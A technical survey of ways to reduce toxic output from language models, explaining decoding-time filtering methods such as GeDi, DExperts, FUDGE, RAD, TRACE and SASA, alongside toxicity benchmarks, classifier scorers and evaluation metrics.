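# Reducing toxic output from language models: activation steering without gradients, reinforcement-learning fine-tuning and decoding-time filtering

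## Toxic continuations, how they are scored, and where a model can be changed

Detoxifying a language model means getting it to produce less toxic (rude, hateful or threatening) text. Language models learn to predict text from huge collections of web pages, some of them abusive, so a model can continue a harmless sentence with an insult. Researchers have tried to prevent this at several points. Activation steering shifts the vectors that pass between the model's layers during generation. Fine-tuning, often by reinforcement learning, changes the weights, which are the numbers the model acquired in training. Decoding-time filtering bans, reweights or rejects tokens just before they are output, without changing the vectors or the weights. The methods differ in how much toxicity they remove, how they affect the quality of the text and how much computation they need. Any comparison depends on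 toxicity scores, which are less reliable than their decimal places imply.

### From prompt to token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and produces text one token at a time. Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, the paper that introduced Linear Semantic Control, write one pass through the model as

$$x_0 = E(s), \qquad x_{t+1} = \ell_{t+1}(x_t), \qquad y = U(x_T).$$

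Here $s$ is the text so far. The embedding $E$ turns each token into a vector. Each layer $\ell_t$ takes in the vectors from the layer below and passes on new ones, and these vectors are the activations (the index $t$ counts layers, not words). After the last layer, the unembedding $U$ produces one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

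$$p(v \mid s) = \frac{e^{y_v/\tau}}{\sum_w e^{y_w/\tau}}.$$

The program then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to $s$ and repeats the process. A higher temperature $\tau$ makes improbable tokens more likely to be drawn.

Suppose the text so far is "My neighbour is a" and the next token can only be "friend", with logit 2, "idiot", with 1.5, or "genius", with 1. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 51%, 31% and 19%. At temperature 0.1 the probability of "friend" is more than 99%, so the insult almost never appears, although nothing inside the model has changed.

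Decoding-time filtering acts at the end of this chain. A blocklist that sets the probability of "idiot" to zero leaves "friend" with 73% and "genius" with 27%. Activation steering acts earlier. It replaces $x_t$ by $x_t + \theta_t$ at one or more layers, and the layers above then compute different logits from the shifted vector, ideally with a lower one for "idiot". Fine-tuning changes the functions $\ell_t$, which affects every later prompt. Prompting changes only $s$.

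What a user needs depends on where the method intervenes. Filtering can work from the output probabilities, but it usually relies on an external toxicity evaluator, which Cheng and Amo Alonso give as one reason it is slow. Steering requires access to the model's internal activations, and fine-tuning requires a training run.

### What "gradient-free at inference" means

A gradient measures how much a score, such as a classifier's estimate of toxicity, would change if each of a set of numbers in the model were changed slightly. Backpropagation computes the gradient by working backwards through the layers. PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models), an early activation method, did this during generation and was slow. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) reports that it took 14 seconds per text, compared with 0.2 seconds for the plain GPT-2 model.

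A method is gradient-free at inference if it needs no backpropagation while the model generates text, even if it needs it beforehand. LiSeCo qualifies because a closed formula gives its correction $\theta_t$. Before LiSeCo can run, however, someone has to collect texts with toxicity labels and fit a linear probe on the activations of each layer to be steered. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, backpropagate through the whole model for 1,000 steps to learn their steering maps. Their method is also gradient-free at inference because each learned map only multiplies every activation value by one constant and adds another.

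*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) lists 13 earlier detoxification methods, of which only PPLM needs gradients during generation. Nine of the 13 need a learned extra module, such as a classifier or a reward model. The paper's own method, TIDE, is gradient-free in another sense, because it estimates a gradient from forward passes alone. It adds random noise to the embeddings of the prompt, generates a continuation from each noisy copy and compares the toxicity scores. TIDE needs no training, but it is slower than a decoding method with a reward model, taking roughly 9 seconds against about 1 second.

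### The prompts

Many detoxification studies draw their prompts from RealToxicityPrompts (RTP). Gehman and colleagues built it from a large scrape of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They scored the sentences for toxicity from 0 to 1, drew 25,000 from each quarter of that scale, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. This gave about 22,000 toxic and 77,000 non-toxic prompts, with an average length of 12 tokens.

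RTP was deliberately sampled this way because toxic sentences are rare online, so toxicity rates on RTP do not represent rates in ordinary use. Half of the 100,000 full sentences scored above 0.5, but only 22,000 of the prompts did, so at least a third of the "non-toxic" prompts are openings of sentences that turned toxic later. Some prompts are much harder than the rest. For 1,225 of them, each of the five unmodified models in the original study produced at least one text with a score of 0.9. Later papers often test on a "challenging" subset of about this size.

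RTP suits models that complete sentences. For chat models, Luong, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models*, built Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET) from a public collection of one million real conversations with 25 chatbots. They kept the first prompt of each conversation if HateBERT, a hate-speech classifier, gave the chatbot's *reply* a hate probability above 0.5, which left 6,571 prompts. They then ran these through five open models and kept the 1,000 prompts whose new replies scored highest on each of six attributes (general toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat). Because the six lists overlap, 2,546 distinct prompts remain. Some are jailbreaks, which users wrote to get round a model's safety training.

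TET's prompts were selected because they drew toxic replies, so toxicity scores on it are high by construction. It also puts the five models used in the selection at a disadvantage, because they are tested on prompts that had already drawn toxic replies from them. In the 2024 tests, average toxicity ranged from 17.9 out of 100 for Llama 2 70B Chat to 58.5 for OpenChat 3.5, one of those five models. ChatGPT 3.5, which was not used in the selection, scored 24.4 on TET and 5.3 on a comparison set of similarly toxic prompts about minority groups.

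### The scorers

No one can read millions of continuations, so researchers score them with a classifier. For most of the past decade that was the Perspective API, a free online service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. It gives each text a "toxicity" score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make others leave the conversation. Researchers usually count a text as toxic if it scores 0.5 or higher. Gehman and colleagues checked the service by hand and found 88% agreement with their own judgements on 100 web documents and 80% on 100 texts generated by GPT-2.

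Researchers disagree about what a Perspective score means. Gehman and colleagues read it as the probability that a text is toxic, because Jigsaw had calibrated it. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reject that reading because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set in which half the comments were toxic. Their objection has merit. If 0.5 means a 50% chance of toxicity in a half-toxic collection, then by Bayes' rule the same score means a chance of about 3% in a collection where 3% of the texts are toxic. Perspective can still rank texts, but the 0.5 threshold is a convention and doesn't mark where a text becomes more likely toxic than not.

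Jigsaw also retrained the model without numbering the versions. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the RTP prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, a net drop of 49% in the number of toxic prompts. So detoxification results from 2021 and 2025 may differ because the scorer changed. Careful authors now rescore every baseline, as Saglam and Kalogerias did.

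Perspective will close after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw will not directly help users migrate. Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests in February. Hartmann and colleagues found 61 papers that had used Perspective to evaluate language models. They have published its scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, which can be used as a baseline but not to score new continuations.

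The usual replacement is s-nlp's *roberta toxicity classifier*, an open model that labels text as neutral or toxic. Its developers fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a text-encoding model, on about two million English comments from three Jigsaw competitions. On one competition's test set it reached an AUC of 0.98, which means that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random neutral one 98% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged comments that are toxic with the share of toxic comments that are flagged, was 0.76. Anyone can download the weights and keep them fixed, which avoids the problem of silent retraining. But the labels come from Jigsaw's data, so agreement between this classifier and Perspective is weak evidence that either is right. Such classifiers also tend to over-flag some dialects and mentions of minority groups.

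### The metrics

Gehman and colleagues sampled $k = 25$ continuations of each prompt, up to 20 tokens long, and defined two measures. With $n$ prompts, and $h(y_{ij})$ for the score of the $j$-th continuation of prompt $i$,

$$\text{expected maximum toxicity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{1 \le j \le k} h(y_{ij}).$$

Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the $k$ continuations scores 0.5 or more.

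Both describe the worst of 25 texts, which can be much more toxic than a typical one. If each continuation is toxic with independent probability 3%, the chance that all 25 are clean is $0.97^{25} \approx 0.47$, so the toxicity probability is about 53%. With 10 continuations it would be 26%, and with three, 9%. Figures with different $k$ are therefore not comparable. The original RTP study drew only 10 continuations per prompt from PPLM because it was so slow, which lowers PPLM's scores relative to those of methods with 25.

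The 53% also assumes that every prompt carries the same risk. If 3% of the prompts always drew toxic text and the others never did, the average rate would still be 3%, but the toxicity probability would be 3% instead of 53%. A method that lowers the toxicity probability may have made the model less toxic on all prompts, or may have removed a small risk spread over many prompts.

The share of outputs flagged as toxic is a simpler measure because it does not depend on $k$. Rodríguez and colleagues generate continuations for 1,000 RTP prompts and replies to all 2,546 TET prompts, and report the percentage that the RoBERTa classifier marks as toxic.

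A model that outputs gibberish will pass any of these tests, so papers add measures of quality. The commonest is perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(s_i \mid s_{<i})\Big),$$

where $s_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before token $i$. A perplexity of 10 means that the scoring model was on average as uncertain as if it had to pick among 10 equally likely tokens. Two different quantities go by this name. Rodríguez and colleagues let the *altered* model score 20,000 fixed Wikipedia sentences, which tests whether it still predicts normal text. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, let an *outside* model score the text that the altered model generates. Low values in this second use are supposed to indicate fluency, though endless repetition also earns them.

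Distinct-n measures variety as the number of different $n$-word sequences divided by the total number of $n$-word sequences. "The dog saw the dog" has three different words out of five, so distinct-1 is 0.6, and three different pairs out of four, so distinct-2 is 0.75. Some papers compute it within one text and others across all continuations of a prompt. The type-token ratio that Macocco and colleagues use is in effect distinct-1 within a single text.

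MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) accuracy is the share of correct answers on a large multiple-choice exam across many subjects, usually with five solved examples before each question. A drop in accuracy can show that an intervention has damaged the model's knowledge, but MMLU doesn't test whether the model still writes well.

### How often current models produce toxic text

In 2020 GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 had toxicity probabilities of 48% to 60% on non-toxic RTP prompts and 87% to 90% on toxic ones. More recent base models, trained only to predict text, seem to do better on non-toxic prompts but no better on toxic ones. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) reports 20.3% on non-toxic prompts and 98.8% on toxic ones for Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the apparent progress may be because Perspective has been retrained. The paper describes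 toxicity probability as an average score, but an average of 98.8% would exceed the maximum of 0.84 it reports for the same texts, so the figures are more likely shares of prompts, as in the RTP study.

Instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests, considerably reduces toxic output on non-toxic prompts. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the toxicity of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B fell to 2.6% on non-toxic prompts but was still 62.8% on toxic ones. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern, with 4.7% and 79.3%. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports that four instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families gave toxic replies to between 34% and 40% of prompts in a stress test with machine-written statements about minority groups. All these models date from 2023 or 2024.

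Later training can undo part of the gain, even when it has nothing to do with toxicity. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared instruction-tuned models with versions trained further to reason step by step. On 1,200 toxic RTP prompts, expected toxicity as scored by Perspective was 17.7% for the instruction-tuned models, 31.4% after reinforcement learning for reasoning and 41.9% after supervised training on worked reasoning. Only the final answers were scored, not the reasoning before them. An explicit instruction to avoid toxic content lowered expected toxicity to 13.5% for the instruction-tuned models and 20.9% for those trained with reinforcement learning, but only to 40.9% for those trained on worked reasoning.

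## Filtering and reweighting tokens during decoding

An ideal decoding-time filter would remove toxic texts from the model's output and keep all other texts in the same proportions. The result is the filtered distribution. Sampling from it one token at a time requires the probability that the text will stay non-toxic after each candidate token. The methods below differ mainly in how they estimate that probability.

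### The filtered distribution and its cost

Let $C$ be the event that the finished text is non-toxic, $s_i$ the next token and $s_{<i}$ the tokens before it. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, use Bayes' rule to obtain the filtered next-token probability, which in full is

$$p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, C) = \frac{p(s_i \mid s_{<i})\; P(C \mid s_{\le i})}{P(C \mid s_{<i})}.$$

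The language model supplies the first factor. The second, $P(C \mid s_{\le i})$, is the probability that the complete text will be non-toxic, given the tokens up to and including $s_i$. The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so the program only has to multiply the two factors for each candidate and rescale the products to sum to 1.

In the earlier example, the probabilities of "friend", "idiot" and "genius" are roughly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If 90% of the texts that continue from "friend" end up non-toxic, along with 20% of those from "idiot" and 80% of those from "genius", multiplying each probability by its non-toxic share gives 0.45, 0.06 and 0.16. Dividing these products by their sum gives new probabilities of about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. "Idiot" keeps a small probability because some of the texts that contain it are acceptable, and "friend" gains more than "genius" because a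 smaller share of its continuations turn toxic.

The KL divergence shows how far this moves the model. Over whole texts $x$, the filter sets toxic texts to zero and divides the probability of every other text by $P(C)$, so

$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_{x} q(x) \ln \frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = -\ln P(C).$$

Let $C$ be the event that a text is non-toxic, and let $q$ be the original model's distribution conditioned on $C$. If 10% of the model's texts are toxic, the KL divergence of $q$ from the original model is $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.105$ nats for the entire text. No other distribution without toxic texts is closer to the original model, because any such distribution $r$ has a divergence of $\text{KL}(r \,\|\, q) - \ln P(C)$, and the first term is never negative.

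When 10% of continuations are toxic, the filter moves only 10% of the probability, so the average of any quality score between 0 and 1 can change by at most 0.1. If a method lowers quality by much more than that on such prompts, the cause is the method's imprecision rather than the removal of toxic text. On harder prompts, where 90% of continuations are toxic, the KL divergence of the filtered distribution from the original is 2.3 nats, and the few acceptable continuations may be strange.

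Computing $P(C \mid s_{\le i})$ exactly is infeasible because it requires summing over all possible continuations. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 tokens still to write, there are about $10^{94}$ of them.

### Banning words and discarding texts

The crudest estimate is a word ban, which assigns a chance of 0 to every token on a list and 1 to all others. This takes almost no time. In *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024) added a ban on 403 words to their own method, SASA, and tested it with Llama 2 7B on the "challenging" RTP prompts. Expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.43 to 0.18, but perplexity rose from 7.2 to 19.7. Perplexity probably rose because the ban acts too late. The model can reach a point where a swear word is by far the most natural continuation, and then has to pick something improbable. A ban also misses hostile sentences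 made of polite words.

Rejection sampling generates a complete text, uses a judge to check whether it is toxic, and starts again if it is. If the judge is right, the accepted texts follow the filtered distribution exactly. This takes $1/P(C)$ attempts on average, where $P(C)$ is the probability that a text is non-toxic, so it takes about 1.1 attempts when 10% of texts are toxic and 100 when 99% are. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, call the approach trivial in principle but possibly very inefficient in practice.

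Best-of-$n$ sampling fixes the number of attempts. The program generates $n$ texts and returns the one with the lowest toxicity score. With a 10% toxicity rate and $n = 4$, all four are toxic only once in 10,000 times. The price is a larger shift of the model. Rank the model's texts from most to least toxic on a scale $u$ from 0 to 1. If there are no ties, the best of $n$ has density $n u^{n-1}$ on this scale, and the divergence is

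$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n = 4$, this is 0.64 nats, six times the value for the perfect filter in the same situation. Best-of-$n$ selects the mildest text even when others are acceptable, so it keeps shifting the output distribution after the toxicity has gone.

Both procedures use only the finished text, so they work with models whose probabilities are hidden. The $n$ attempts can run in parallel, but the user sees nothing until the judge has evaluated a complete text.

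### Guide models

To filter while the text is still growing, a program needs an estimate for every candidate token at every step. GeDi (short for generative discriminator) gets it from a second, smaller language model. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, fine-tuned a GPT-2 with 345 million parameters on labelled texts, each paired with a code for its class. The guide can then predict the next token of a non-toxic text or of a toxic one, depending on the code. At each step it runs once under each code, and Bayes' rule turns the two predictions into a class probability:

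$$P_\theta(C \mid s_{\le i}) = \frac{P(C)\, P_\theta(s_{\le i} \mid C)^{\alpha/i}}{P(C)\, P_\theta(s_{\le i} \mid C)^{\alpha/i} + P(\bar C)\, P_\theta(s_{\le i} \mid \bar C)^{\alpha/i}}.$$

Here $\bar C$ is toxic text, $\alpha$ is a learned scale, and dividing by $i$ adjusts for text length. An ordinary classifier would have to reprocess the text with each candidate token appended. Krause and colleagues estimate that their shortcut reduces computation by a factor of about 10,000. Comparing the two classes also cancels out tendencies they share. For example, a guide model trained on film reviews gives "cinematic" a high probability under both codes, so the word gains no advantage.

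Krause and colleagues raise this probability to a power $\omega > 1$ before multiplying, whereas Bayes' rule would use $\omega = 1$. They then drop many of the lowest-scoring tokens. In the three-word example, $\omega = 5$ would give 0.82, 0.0003 and 0.18. This nearly eliminates the insult, but it also makes "friend" much more likely relative to "genius", although both are mostly harmless. The guide also has a subtler bias, because it learned how the texts in its training data turned out, and the base model's own continuations may turn out differently.

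DExperts uses two guides. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, combine the base model with an "expert" and an "anti-expert", language models trained on non-toxic and toxic text. The program adds the expert's logits to those of the base model and subtracts the anti-expert's, with a strength $\alpha$. In terms of probabilities,

$$p'(s_i) \;\propto\; p(s_i)\left(\frac{p^{+}(s_i)}{p^{-}(s_i)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

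A token's score rises if the expert assigns it a higher probability than the anti-expert does. These two models can be much smaller than the base model, and because the method works only on output probabilities, Liu and colleagues could apply it to GPT-3 without having its weights. But the ratio compares probabilities only for the next token, so the formula accounts for where the text is heading only as far as the two models' predictions happen to reflect it.

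Kwak, Kim and Hwang (2022), in *Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space*, tested GeDi and DExperts on GPT-2 with 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. On toxic prompts, GeDi lowered expected maximum toxicity from 0.75 to 0.31, and DExperts to 0.42. On non-toxic prompts, DExperts did better, reducing it from 0.51 to 0.28, compared with 0.37 for GeDi. GeDi also nearly halved word variety, as measured by distinct-1, from 0.59 to 0.32.

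Kwak and colleagues propose ADLM, which gets toxic and non-toxic logits from a single model. They add one trainable transformer block on top of the frozen GPT-2 and run it once with a "toxic" marker and once with a "non-toxic" marker. If a token's toxic logit is higher than its non-toxic logit, ADLM lowers the non-toxic logit by a multiple of the gap. It leaves all other tokens unchanged. ADLM reached 0.28 on toxic prompts and 0.22 on non-toxic prompts. It has 131 million parameters in total, compared with 709 million for GeDi and its base model.

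FUDGE (Future Discriminators for Generation) follows Bayes' rule more closely. Yang and Klein train a small classifier on the beginnings of labelled texts. A 30-token text supplies 30 training examples, one for each prefix, all with the label of the complete text, so the classifier learns to predict that label before the text is finished. During generation, FUDGE takes the 200 most likely tokens, multiplies each token's probability by the classifier's output and rescales the results.

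Yang and Klein's poetry test shows the effect of looking ahead most clearly. They asked GPT-2 to complete Shakespearean couplets with a line in the right metre that rhymed and ended a sentence. FUDGE succeeded on 44% of the couplets and a fine-tuned model on 21%, while the unmodified model and PPLM completed none. In one couplet, FUDGE needed a rhyme for "fear" on the tenth syllable. Instead of writing "clear" right after the seventh, it wrote "pretty" first so that the rhyme fell in the right place. Yang and Klein did not test toxicity. They say the method cannot guarantee the desired attribute, because the classifier is only an approximation and the program considers only 200 candidates.

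Reward-augmented decoding (RAD), a method from 2023, replaces the classifier by a reward model $r$ that scores the text so far with each of the most likely tokens appended:

$$p'(s_i) \;\propto\; p(s_i)\; e^{\beta\, r(s_{\le i})}.$$

The reward model processes text only from left to right, so it can reuse its computations for earlier tokens and process only the new one at each step. Raising the strength $\beta$ lowers toxicity but makes the text less fluent. On non-toxic prompts with GPT-2 Large, Ko and colleagues report an expected maximum toxicity of 0.33 without RAD, 0.18 at $\beta = 100$ and 0.11 at $\beta = 500$. Perplexity rose from 6.6 to 7.5 and then 10.1. As with GeDi's exponent, a high $\beta$ moves probabilities well beyond the filtered distribution and favours the least toxic token over other acceptable ones.

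### Looking ahead with a hidden Markov model

GeDi, FUDGE and RAD learn from labelled examples to predict how a partial text will turn out. TRACE, the method of Weng and colleagues, computes this prediction by summing over possible continuations. The sum is intractable for the language model itself, so TRACE uses a simpler model, a hidden Markov model (HMM). An HMM moves among a fixed set of hidden states, and at each step the current state alone determines the probabilities of the token and of the next state. Given the current state $z$, the earlier tokens have no further effect on the future, so a program can sum over all possible continuations state by state. TRACE has four steps.

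1. Sample 10 million texts from the base model and fit an HMM with 4,096 states to them. For GPT-2 Large this took about 20 hours on one GPU, and it has to happen only once per base model.
2. Give every token $v$ in the vocabulary a weight $w(v)$ between 0 and 1, so that the product of the weights in a text approximates its non-toxicity as scored by Perspective. This takes about 10 seconds.
3. Working backwards from the last position $n$, compute for each state the expected product of all weights still to come: $R_n(z) = 1$ and
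$$R_i(z) = \sum_{z'} p(z' \mid z)\, R_{i+1}(z') \sum_v p(v \mid z')\, w(v).$$
4. During generation, update the probabilities of the states after each token and multiply the base model's probability for each candidate by
$$P(C \mid s_{\le i}) \approx \prod_{j \le i} w(s_j)\; \sum_z p(z \mid s_{\le i})\, R_i(z).$$

In a simple example, an HMM has a calm state and a hostile state, and one more word follows the candidate word, with no change of state in between. Rude words have weight 0.1 and all others have weight 1. If the calm state emits a rude word 1% of the time and the hostile state does so 30% of the time, the expected weights of the next word are 0.99 and 0.73. Each candidate's score is its own weight times the expected weight of the next word. If the candidate "friend", which has weight 1, leaves the HMM in the calm state with probability 90%, its score is $0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times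 0.73 \approx 0.96$. If "idiot", which has weight 0.1, leads to the hostile state with probability 80%, its score is $0.1 \times (0.2 \times 0.99 + 0.8 \times 0.73) \approx 0.08$.

On 10,000 RTP prompts, TRACE lowered GPT-2 Large's expected maximum toxicity from 0.39 to 0.19 and its toxicity probability from 25% to 2.6%. Perplexity rose from 25.6 to 27.5, and distinct-2 stayed at 0.87. These results roughly match the theory, which predicts that a good approximation to the filter will remove most of the toxicity and change little else. A variant that sharpens the estimated chances during generation lowered the two toxicity measures further, to 0.16 and 1.6%, but raised perplexity to 29.8. Results for the newer Gemma 2B were similar.

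TRACE's lead over earlier methods is less certain. Weng and colleagues copied most of the figures for those methods from older papers, which had used older versions of Perspective. Ko and colleagues report the same perplexities for GeDi, DExperts and PPLM as Weng and colleagues do, presumably for the same generated texts, but much lower toxicity. DExperts has an expected maximum toxicity of 0.31 in Weng and colleagues' paper and 0.20 in Ko and colleagues'. TRACE's 0.19 is only slightly better than 0.20, although its perplexity is lower than DExperts'.

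The weak part of TRACE is the classifier in step 2, which scores text by multiplying word weights. It gives similar scores to "he is an idiot" and "nobody should call him an idiot", and it cannot detect a threat made of ordinary words. Its cross-entropy against Perspective's scores was 0.386, compared with 0.007 for a neural classifier (lower is better). Weng and colleagues conclude that an exact sum over possible continuations makes up for a crude classifier. That may hold for RTP, where much of the toxicity is swearing, but may fail for text that is hostile without being rude.

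The HMM is also crude. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a standard HMM predicts almost the same words after "they fired the coach after just one" as after "they fired the employee after just one". The paper's method, LTLA (Learning to Look Ahead), therefore takes the HMM's state probabilities from the language model, which has already processed the text. A single linear layer followed by a softmax computes these probabilities from the language model's last activation $h$, as $\text{softmax}(Wh + b)$. One ordinary HMM step then accounts for each candidate token, and the backward table of step 3 is unchanged.

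This made the HMM much better at predicting the next token, lowering its perplexity by 60%, but it improved detoxification only slightly. Expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.163 with the sharpened TRACE to 0.152, and toxicity probability from 1.6% to 1.5%. Since LTLA inherits the word weights, the judge may now limit the result. In a test on 1,000-token texts with a 128-token lookahead, LTLA lowered expected maximum toxicity from 0.37 to 0.16 without raising perplexity.

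### Using the model as its own guide

Two recent methods use no guide and instead get the signal from the base model's own activations. They still count as filtering because they change only the output probabilities.

Self-disciplined autoregressive sampling (SASA), by Ko and colleagues, starts with two million human-labelled comments. The base model processes each comment, and the program keeps the activation $g$ at the last token. From the average activation of the non-toxic comments, $\mu_1$, that of the toxic ones, $\mu_2$, and their shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a formula gives the best linear boundary on the assumption that both groups are normally distributed:

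$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_2), \qquad b = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_1 + \mu_2), \qquad m = \frac{w^\top (g - b)}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

The margin $m$ is positive on the non-toxic side. During generation, the program appends each likely candidate token to the text and computes the resulting margin. It then applies a softmax to the margins to get $\pi_m$ and adds $\beta \pi_m$ to the logits. RAD uses the same formula but gets its score from a different source.

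Ko and colleagues prove that, for a single token, the rule gives the best trade-off between expected $\pi_m$ and KL divergence from the original model. Reinforcement learning optimises the same kind of objective during training. However, choosing each token optimally may not produce the best full text, and the margin reflects the text so far, not how it is likely to end.

With Llama 2 7B, SASA did better than RAD on challenging prompts, but RAD did better on non-toxic ones. On challenging prompts, SASA at its strongest setting lowered expected maximum toxicity from the unmodified model's 0.87 to 0.43, with a perplexity of 7.2. RAD lowered it to 0.48, with a perplexity of 7.3. On non-toxic prompts, both methods reached a toxicity of about 0.145, but RAD's perplexity was 6.4 and SASA's was 7.3. SASA worked particularly well on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, where it lowered expected maximum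 toxicity on challenging prompts from 0.73 to 0.23, though Ko and colleagues give no perplexity for that test. They suggest that instruction tuning makes toxicity easier to read from the activations.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DSCD*, compare layers with each other. DSCD (Detoxification with Self-Constrained Decoding) applies the unembedding to intermediate layers as well as the last, so that each layer yields its own next-token distribution. The program picks out three of them. The "toxic" layer $T$ is the one whose activations differ most between a safe and an unsafe reply, the "safety" layer $S$ has the distribution furthest from that of $T$, and the "hallucination" layer $H$ has the one furthest from the output layer $E$. It then computes

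$$q_B = q_H - q_S + q_T, \qquad p'(s_i) \;\propto\; \frac{q_E(s_i)}{q_B(s_i)},$$

and considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability. The argument for this combination is mostly intuitive. $q_B$ can even be negative for a token that the safety layer favours, in which case the logarithm that Dong and colleagues use is undefined.

Detoxification can also mean giving safe answers to harmful requests, as it does for DSCD. On the SafeEdit benchmark, DSCD raised the average share of safe answers from 58% to 66% for Llama 2 7B Chat and from 42% to 58% for Qwen2 7B Instruct. To locate the toxic layer, it used a safe and an unsafe reply to each request, which a deployed system would not have. A faster mode that fixes the toxic layer in advance (the 28th for Llama 2) reached 62% for Llama 2 and 56% for Qwen2. These figures do not show how DSCD would perform on RTP.

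### Methods that backpropagate during generation

PPLM, the early activation method, relies on a small classifier that reads the model's last hidden layer and estimates the probability of the desired attribute. Before each token, the program backpropagates from this estimate into the model's stored activations $H$, moves them a small step in the direction that raises it,

$$H \leftarrow H + \eta\, \nabla_H \log P(C \mid H),$$

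and runs the model again. It repeats this up to 10 times and only then draws a token. Krause and colleagues measured 3.1 seconds per token for PPLM on GPT-2 XL and 0.06 seconds for the plain model.

The size of PPLM's benefit is doubtful. Ko and colleagues found that its expected maximum toxicity was higher than that of unmodified GPT-2 Large, 0.38 against 0.33. Kwak and colleagues found a clear reduction, from 0.51 to 0.32 on non-toxic prompts, but they followed the original RTP study in drawing only 10 continuations per prompt from PPLM, which makes its score look better than it should.

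Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing (DAB) backpropagates too, though only through the judge. Pynadath and Zhang (2025), in *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*, let the model write a complete draft and then revise it repeatedly. The judge is a RoBERTa classifier, and its gradient shows for each position which other tokens would make the draft less toxic. The program samples a replacement $b_i$ for each position from these gradients. The resulting sequence may be ungrammatical, so it serves only as a guide. The model writes a new draft, choosing at each position the token $v$ with the highest value of

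$$y_v - w_i\, r_i\, \lVert e(b_i) - e(v) \rVert^2,$$

where $y_v$ is the logit, $e$ the token's embedding, $w_i$ a chosen weight and $r_i$ a factor that brings the penalty to the same scale as the logits. Tokens close in meaning to the suggested one thus lose least. After a number of rounds the program returns the least toxic draft.

DAB's judge always scores a whole text, so DAB doesn't need to predict how a partial text will continue. On 1,000 RTP prompts, its expected maximum toxicity was 0.21, while four rival methods scored between 0.26 and 0.27. The share of its texts predicted to be toxic was 6.8%, no better than the best rival, BOLT. BOLT also revises drafts, but it backpropagates through the language model, and it generated 9.5 tokens per second while DAB generated 23.

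### Where filtering breaks

The main objection to filtering used to be that it was slow. The ratios below come from different machines and base models, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Method | Extra parts during generation | Time relative to the plain model | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi | one guide, run under two codes | 1.6 | Krause and colleagues |
| GeDi | the same | 2.9 | Kwak and colleagues |
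| DExperts | two guides | 6.7 | Kwak and colleagues |
| RAD | reward model | 1.9 to 2.6 | Ko and colleagues |
| SASA | linear boundary | 1.1 to 1.4 | Ko and colleagues |
| TRACE | HMM and word weights | 1.1 | Weng and colleagues |
| LTLA | HMM, word weights and linear layer | 1.14 | Yidou-Weng and colleagues |
| DSCD, fast mode | none | 0.9 to 1.2 | Dong and colleagues |
| PPLM | small classifier, with backpropagation | 52 | Krause and colleagues |

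The newest methods add little delay. All the methods in the table except PPLM can show each token as soon as it is chosen, without backpropagation. Ko and colleagues ran RAD without its caching, so it probably adds less delay than they measured. DAB and the methods that discard whole texts make the user wait for a finished draft.

Every reweighting method needs the probabilities of many candidate tokens, and SASA, LTLA, DSCD and PPLM also need activations. A customer of a hosted model often gets only the text, and then the provider has to do the filtering. GeDi and FUDGE also require a guide with the same tokenizer as the base model, so switching to another model family can mean training a new guide.

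A guide's errors carry over into the output, because the formula has no way to correct them. If a guide swapped the chances of "idiot" and "genius" in the three-word example, the probability of the insult would rise from 0.30 to 0.33. Real guides make similar errors. Kwak and colleagues found that DExperts failed to reduce threats, although it reduced other kinds of toxicity. They also found that Perspective gave high "flirtation" scores to harmless sentences containing words such as "she" and "women", so a guide trained on those scores would steer the model away from writing about women.

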